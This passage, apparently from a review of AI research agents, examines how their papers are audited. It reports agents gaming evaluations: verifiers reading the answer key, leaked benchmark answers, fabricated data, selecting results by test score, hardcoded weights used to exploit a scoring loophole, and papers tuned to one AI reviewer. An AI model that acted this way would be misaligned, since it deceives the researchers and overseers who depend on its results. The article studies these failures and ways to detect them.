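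- A program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key.
- A prompt gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover.
- A script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

A hundred seconds after the editor posted a warning, another agent checked its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it, and withdrew it. Without the leak, its accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, which was no longer statistically significant.

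### Reading the paper and running the code

The journal's text-only referees caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts. They also raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because those versions stated the limitation. According to the editor, such referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". If half of all drafts were broken, an objection would raise the chance that the draft was broken only from 50% to 52% (11 out of 21).

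Their criticisms were still useful as leads. A guest editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the deposited data. Major criticisms overturned a headline conclusion in 77 of 156 cases, and minor ones did so in 24 of 120. So about half of the "major" problems left the conclusion standing, while a fifth of the "minor" ones were fatal, and it took a test to find out which. (These figures don't give the share of bad papers, since one paper can attract several criticisms.)

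Many of the agents also ran on the same families of models, so they shared blind spots. The same problem may affect VeriLoop, where Codex audited some of its own projects. One partial remedy is to draw reviewers from different model families. *No. 036* (Torres, 2026) describes MoltJournal, a preprint server for agents that does this where possible. Petter Törnberg of the University of Amsterdam created the server.

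Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, measured how much access to the files helps more directly than ResearchArena did. They kept the same auditor throughout, whereas in ResearchArena the reviewers and their instructions changed along with access to the files. They studied two earlier systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which are much weaker than current agents.

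Luo and colleagues first tested whether these systems made four kinds of methodological error. They invented a task so that no model could have seen it in training. The systems had to write programs that learned hidden rules about sequences of coloured shapes, such as "accept the sequence if it has exactly three triangles".

To detect leaks, the auditors secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels. A program that has learned the rule perfectly should score about 80% or 70%, since it will disagree with every flipped label. In four of 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported scores between 97% and 100%. It had replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data it made up, rather than looking at the test labels, and its papers didn't always mention the replacement.

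Luo and colleagues also tested how the systems chose which result to report. They gave each system five candidate experiments and reversed the test scores, so that the candidate with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 chose that candidate in 49% of trials, compared with none before the reversal. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%. Choosing by test score inflates the reported result, just as repeating a run until it scores well does. Someone who reads only the paper cannot tell that there were four other candidates.

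Luo and colleagues then gave finished projects to an auditor running Gemini 2.5 Flash and told it which error to look for. They used 200 projects for each type of error, half with the error and half without, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Error | Accuracy with the paper alone | Accuracy with paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
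| Misuse of metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Choosing results by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

With the paper alone, the auditor did barely better than chance. The improvement for leakage probably overstates the value of seeing the files, because Luo and colleagues planted those errors by editing the code and logs. If the text of the paper stayed the same, an auditor who saw only the paper had nothing to find. They also planted cases of metric misuse, but accuracy rose by at least 15 percentage points for the other two errors too.

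Even with the files, this auditor wasn't accurate enough to reject papers by itself. It caught 78% of the flawed projects but flagged 30% of the sound ones. If 10 of 100 projects had a given error, it would flag about 8 of those 10 and 27 of the other 90, so fewer than one flag in four would be correct. Newer models probably do better, as VeriLoop's small test suggests.

Auditors also need files they can navigate easily. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) had agents audit 50 claims from each of three research systems. The audits were less accurate for the two other systems than for DiscoveryAgent, which links the evidence for a claim in one record. In one case, all the evidence was in the logs but scattered across separate experiments. An outside comparison would be more convincing, because the developers were testing their own format against its rivals.

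### What a result means

Running the code helped less with interpretation. In the 936-agent study, 552 abstracts reported a null result, and 68% of those presented the lack of a significant effect as proof of no effect. The agents' own journal flagged exaggerated claims in about three quarters of its submissions.

An invented example shows why the inference is wrong. A method raises accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 50% to 60%, and an agent tests it on 50 questions. The method must get at least 33 right for the result to be significant at the usual 5% level, which will happen only about 24% of the time. The other 76% of the time, an agent that reasons like the ones in the study will report that the method does nothing. An auditor who recomputes the accuracy from the files will miss this mistake, because the accuracy itself is correct.

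Agents sometimes completely misread what they measured. One agent plotted thousands of rate-limit errors, which occur when a program sends too many requests to a service, as a "collapse" of self-improvement. The numbers were real, and a reader could trace each one through a ledger.

### A record that was already out of date

Some false claims can't be detected by reading the agent's files. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a system that chooses an open problem, writes a program to check answers, searches for an answer better than the best one known, and reports what it finds. Before the search starts, a second agent with internet access audits the problem. It tries to fool the checking program with invalid answers and makes sure that the best known answer is up to date.

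In an October 2026 run, the first agent chose a problem about error-correcting codes. The aim was to find the largest set of 16-bit words that remain distinguishable after any two bits of a word are lost. The agent cited a 2026 paper for a record of 215 words and proposed to start from a public code with 208.

The auditing agent found that a public leaderboard already listed codes with 216 to 223 words. It downloaded the largest, confirmed that it was valid, and rejected the task. The first agent then raised the target to 223. The search found nothing better, and the final report called the result a tie. The run cost $9.86, including $1.90 for the two rounds of auditing.

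Ganesan says that without the audit, the system would have announced a known code as a new record. That is likely but not certain, since the search would still have had to get from 208 words to at least 216. Checking the logs against the code would not have revealed the problem, because the first agent had accurately quoted an outdated source.

The next run had an error that every check missed. The task was to find a smaller sorting network, which is a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts any list of 31 numbers in order. The record was 180 comparisons. The agent meant to score a network with 186 comparisons as 0 and one with 175 as 1, but it swapped the two scores, so a network with *n* comparisons scored (*n* − 175) / 11. The record scored 0.45, and a record-breaking network with 179 comparisons would have scored only 0.36.

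The software had checked that known networks got the right number of comparisons, but not that better networks got higher scores. The auditor assumed that they did and wrote that the record scored 0.55. The agent that wrote the final report noticed that 0.55 and 0.45 didn't match, but didn't work out why. The error did no damage because the search found no better network. If it had found one, the system would have scored it as worse and left it out of the report.

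Comparing the scores for 186 and 180 would have exposed the error at once, and Ganesan plans to add this check. Ganesan had made the same mistake by hand in an earlier project and caught it before any agent ran.

Ganesan's experience also suggests that people can audit agents with little effort by reading their notes. Agents exploited loopholes in the scoring four times, and in two cases they had described the loophole in their own reports before Ganesan noticed it in the scores. In one of these, an agent building a very small model to add numbers got the count down to "one parameter" by writing four of the model's weights into the program as constants. It listed this when asked about risks for a reviewer. Ganesan didn't search the logs systematically for other attempts, so there may have been loopholes that no agent mentioned.

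### An agent that passed its audits

The best results so far come from ScientistTwo, a system built mainly at Google. In *ScientistTwo*, Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026) gave it 107 problems from papers accepted at leading machine-learning conferences. It beat the published method on 86 of them. The average improvement was 25.2%, but the median was 7.7%, so a few very large gains pull up the average. A paper took two to three days and cost about $3,800.

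ScientistTwo also removes components from a successful method to see which ones matter. If some don't help, it revises the method and keeps the revision only if the results improve. ResearchArena's guidelines also included such ablations, but its agents often ran out of time or skipped them. An ungrounded addition would therefore be much less likely to remain in a method produced by ScientistTwo.

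Nam and colleagues then audited the papers in four ways, using a procedure from *ScientistOne* (2026), a paper on an earlier system. The table compares the final papers with those from a version of ScientistTwo that lacked three agents for finding and repairing faults.

| What the audit checked | Without repair agents | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the code gives the reported scores | 50 of 50 papers | 49 of 49 papers |
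| The code breaks the task's rules or games the score | 1 of 50 papers | 0 of 49 papers |
| References are invented | 19 of 1,840 | 0 of 1,814 |
| The paper describes what the code does | 39 of 50 papers | 49 of 49 papers |

Other systems did much worse in the same kind of audit. *ScientistOne* reports that the described method matched the code in only 5 of 15 papers by The AI Scientist v2 and 3 of 15 by AutoResearchClaw. AutoResearchClaw's registry checks numbers, so it wouldn't catch a false description of the method.

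The perfect scores come from an audit that Nam and colleagues ran on their own system, covering only the 49 papers based on problems from one conference. Repair agents had also just checked those papers for most of the same faults. For example, one agent compared the code with the paper and another corrected the text. Their corrections are real and help make the papers accurate, but the audit may miss whatever the repair agents missed. An audit by another team, for faults the system wasn't built to check for, would be a harder test.

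None of the four audits checks for lucky results either. ScientistTwo tries many ideas on the full benchmark and picks the best, so part of the best idea's measured gain may be chance. Rerunning the same code can reproduce a lucky score, so it doesn't rule this out. Luck is unlikely to explain most of the larger gains, but it could matter for the four successful problems from ICLR, where the median gain was 2.2%.

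Reviews by nine experienced researchers are better evidence of quality. The researchers compared ScientistTwo's papers on 33 of the problems with accepted human papers, on a scale where 3 means equal and higher scores favour the system. The overall average was 3.0. ScientistTwo scored highest on its choice of benchmarks and comparisons (3.5) and slightly below the human papers on the soundness of its methods (2.9).

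The scores from AI reviewers are harder to interpret. ScientistTwo revises its papers using comments from one AI reviewer, ScholarPeer. Over two rounds of revision, ScholarPeer's average score rose from 5.2 to 6.9 and then to 7.6. Stanford's AI reviewer, which ScientistTwo didn't use, gave the papers 5.6, 5.8 and 5.7 at the same stages. The first round may have improved the papers a little, but the second seems to have fitted them to ScholarPeer's scoring more than it improved them.

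ScientistTwo is strong evidence that agents can do careful research when they have something to measure it against. Each of its problems came with a published method and a score to beat, and people had already judged each question worth asking. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that the system mostly refines existing methods and doesn't yet consistently produce the conceptual advances found in the best conference papers.

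### Whether an addition was worth making

In the 936-agent study, two Gemini models rated 202 agent studies and 202 matched human preprints on a ten-point scale, with authorship hidden. The agent studies scored about two points higher on experimental rigour and on how well their claims fitted the evidence, but 0.39 points lower on novelty and 0.30 lower on significance.

Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) overstated the result when it reported that the agents' research was more rigorous than human research. The agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured procedure for replicating studies. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones. Both raters also read only the text, and in the same study all 21 text-only judging setups failed a simple sanity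 check that used scrambled text.

A second comparison covers 125 agent studies and 166 human papers from major conferences, all on continual learning, which is about teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones. This comparison doesn't depend on small differences in ratings like those in the first.

| | Agent studies | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem | 20% | 90% |
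| Proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method | 11% | 76% |

The comparison favours the human papers because conferences select for new methods that work, and the agent studies faced no such selection. Even so, the gap is very large. Most of the agent studies only diagnosed a problem in a test environment that the agent had built itself, much as the "demand volatility" index did. In controlled trials, showing agents one another's scores made them cluster around an early leader rather than encouraging variety.

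*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) provides indirect evidence on whether an auditing agent could tell which of these studies were worth doing. Models saw pairs of proposals for AI safety research and had to pick the one that experienced researchers preferred. The researchers had discussed their disagreements first, and the benchmark kept only judgments they felt strongly about, which left 92 pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with them 60% of the time, while Baig and colleagues estimate that another experienced researcher would agree 77% of the time.

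With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from guessing. The 77% estimated for people is well above that range.

One reader of the *TASTE* forum post objected that the judges had too few resources to form a considered opinion. The criticism is fair and applies to people as well as models. The test also measures agreement with researchers, not whether the proposals they preferred led to better research.

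Models did far better in TasteVal than in TASTE. In TasteVal, Sherburn had them choose experiments on problems with a fixed score, so a model could learn from the result of a poor experiment and choose a better one, whereas in TASTE it had to judge a proposal before anybody had tried it. The two tests differ in other ways too, but the contrast fits what happened in the open-ended projects, where agents could improve a measurable method but struggled to decide whether to pursue a different one.

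Agreement with experts is also an imperfect standard because most of them may overlook a good idea. *IdeaTaste* (2026) therefore looked at AI proposals that did not match what researchers went on to publish. In a blinded study, experts judged these proposals less feasible and less likely to succeed than human papers that were similarly atypical of the field. So the models don't seem to be finding neglected good ideas. But the human papers had an advantage, because the ideas in them had already worked well enough to be written up.

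*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) reports a much larger survey, in which 6,749 scientists rated AI-generated ideas based on their own papers. Automated judges agreed only weakly with the scientists. A small model trained on the scientists' ratings predicted their judgments up to 27% better than leading models did, which suggests that developers could build auditors that judge ideas better. However, the scientists favoured ideas that resembled their own and cared more about whether an idea was probably true than whether it was new. An auditor trained on their ratings might well learn the same preferences.
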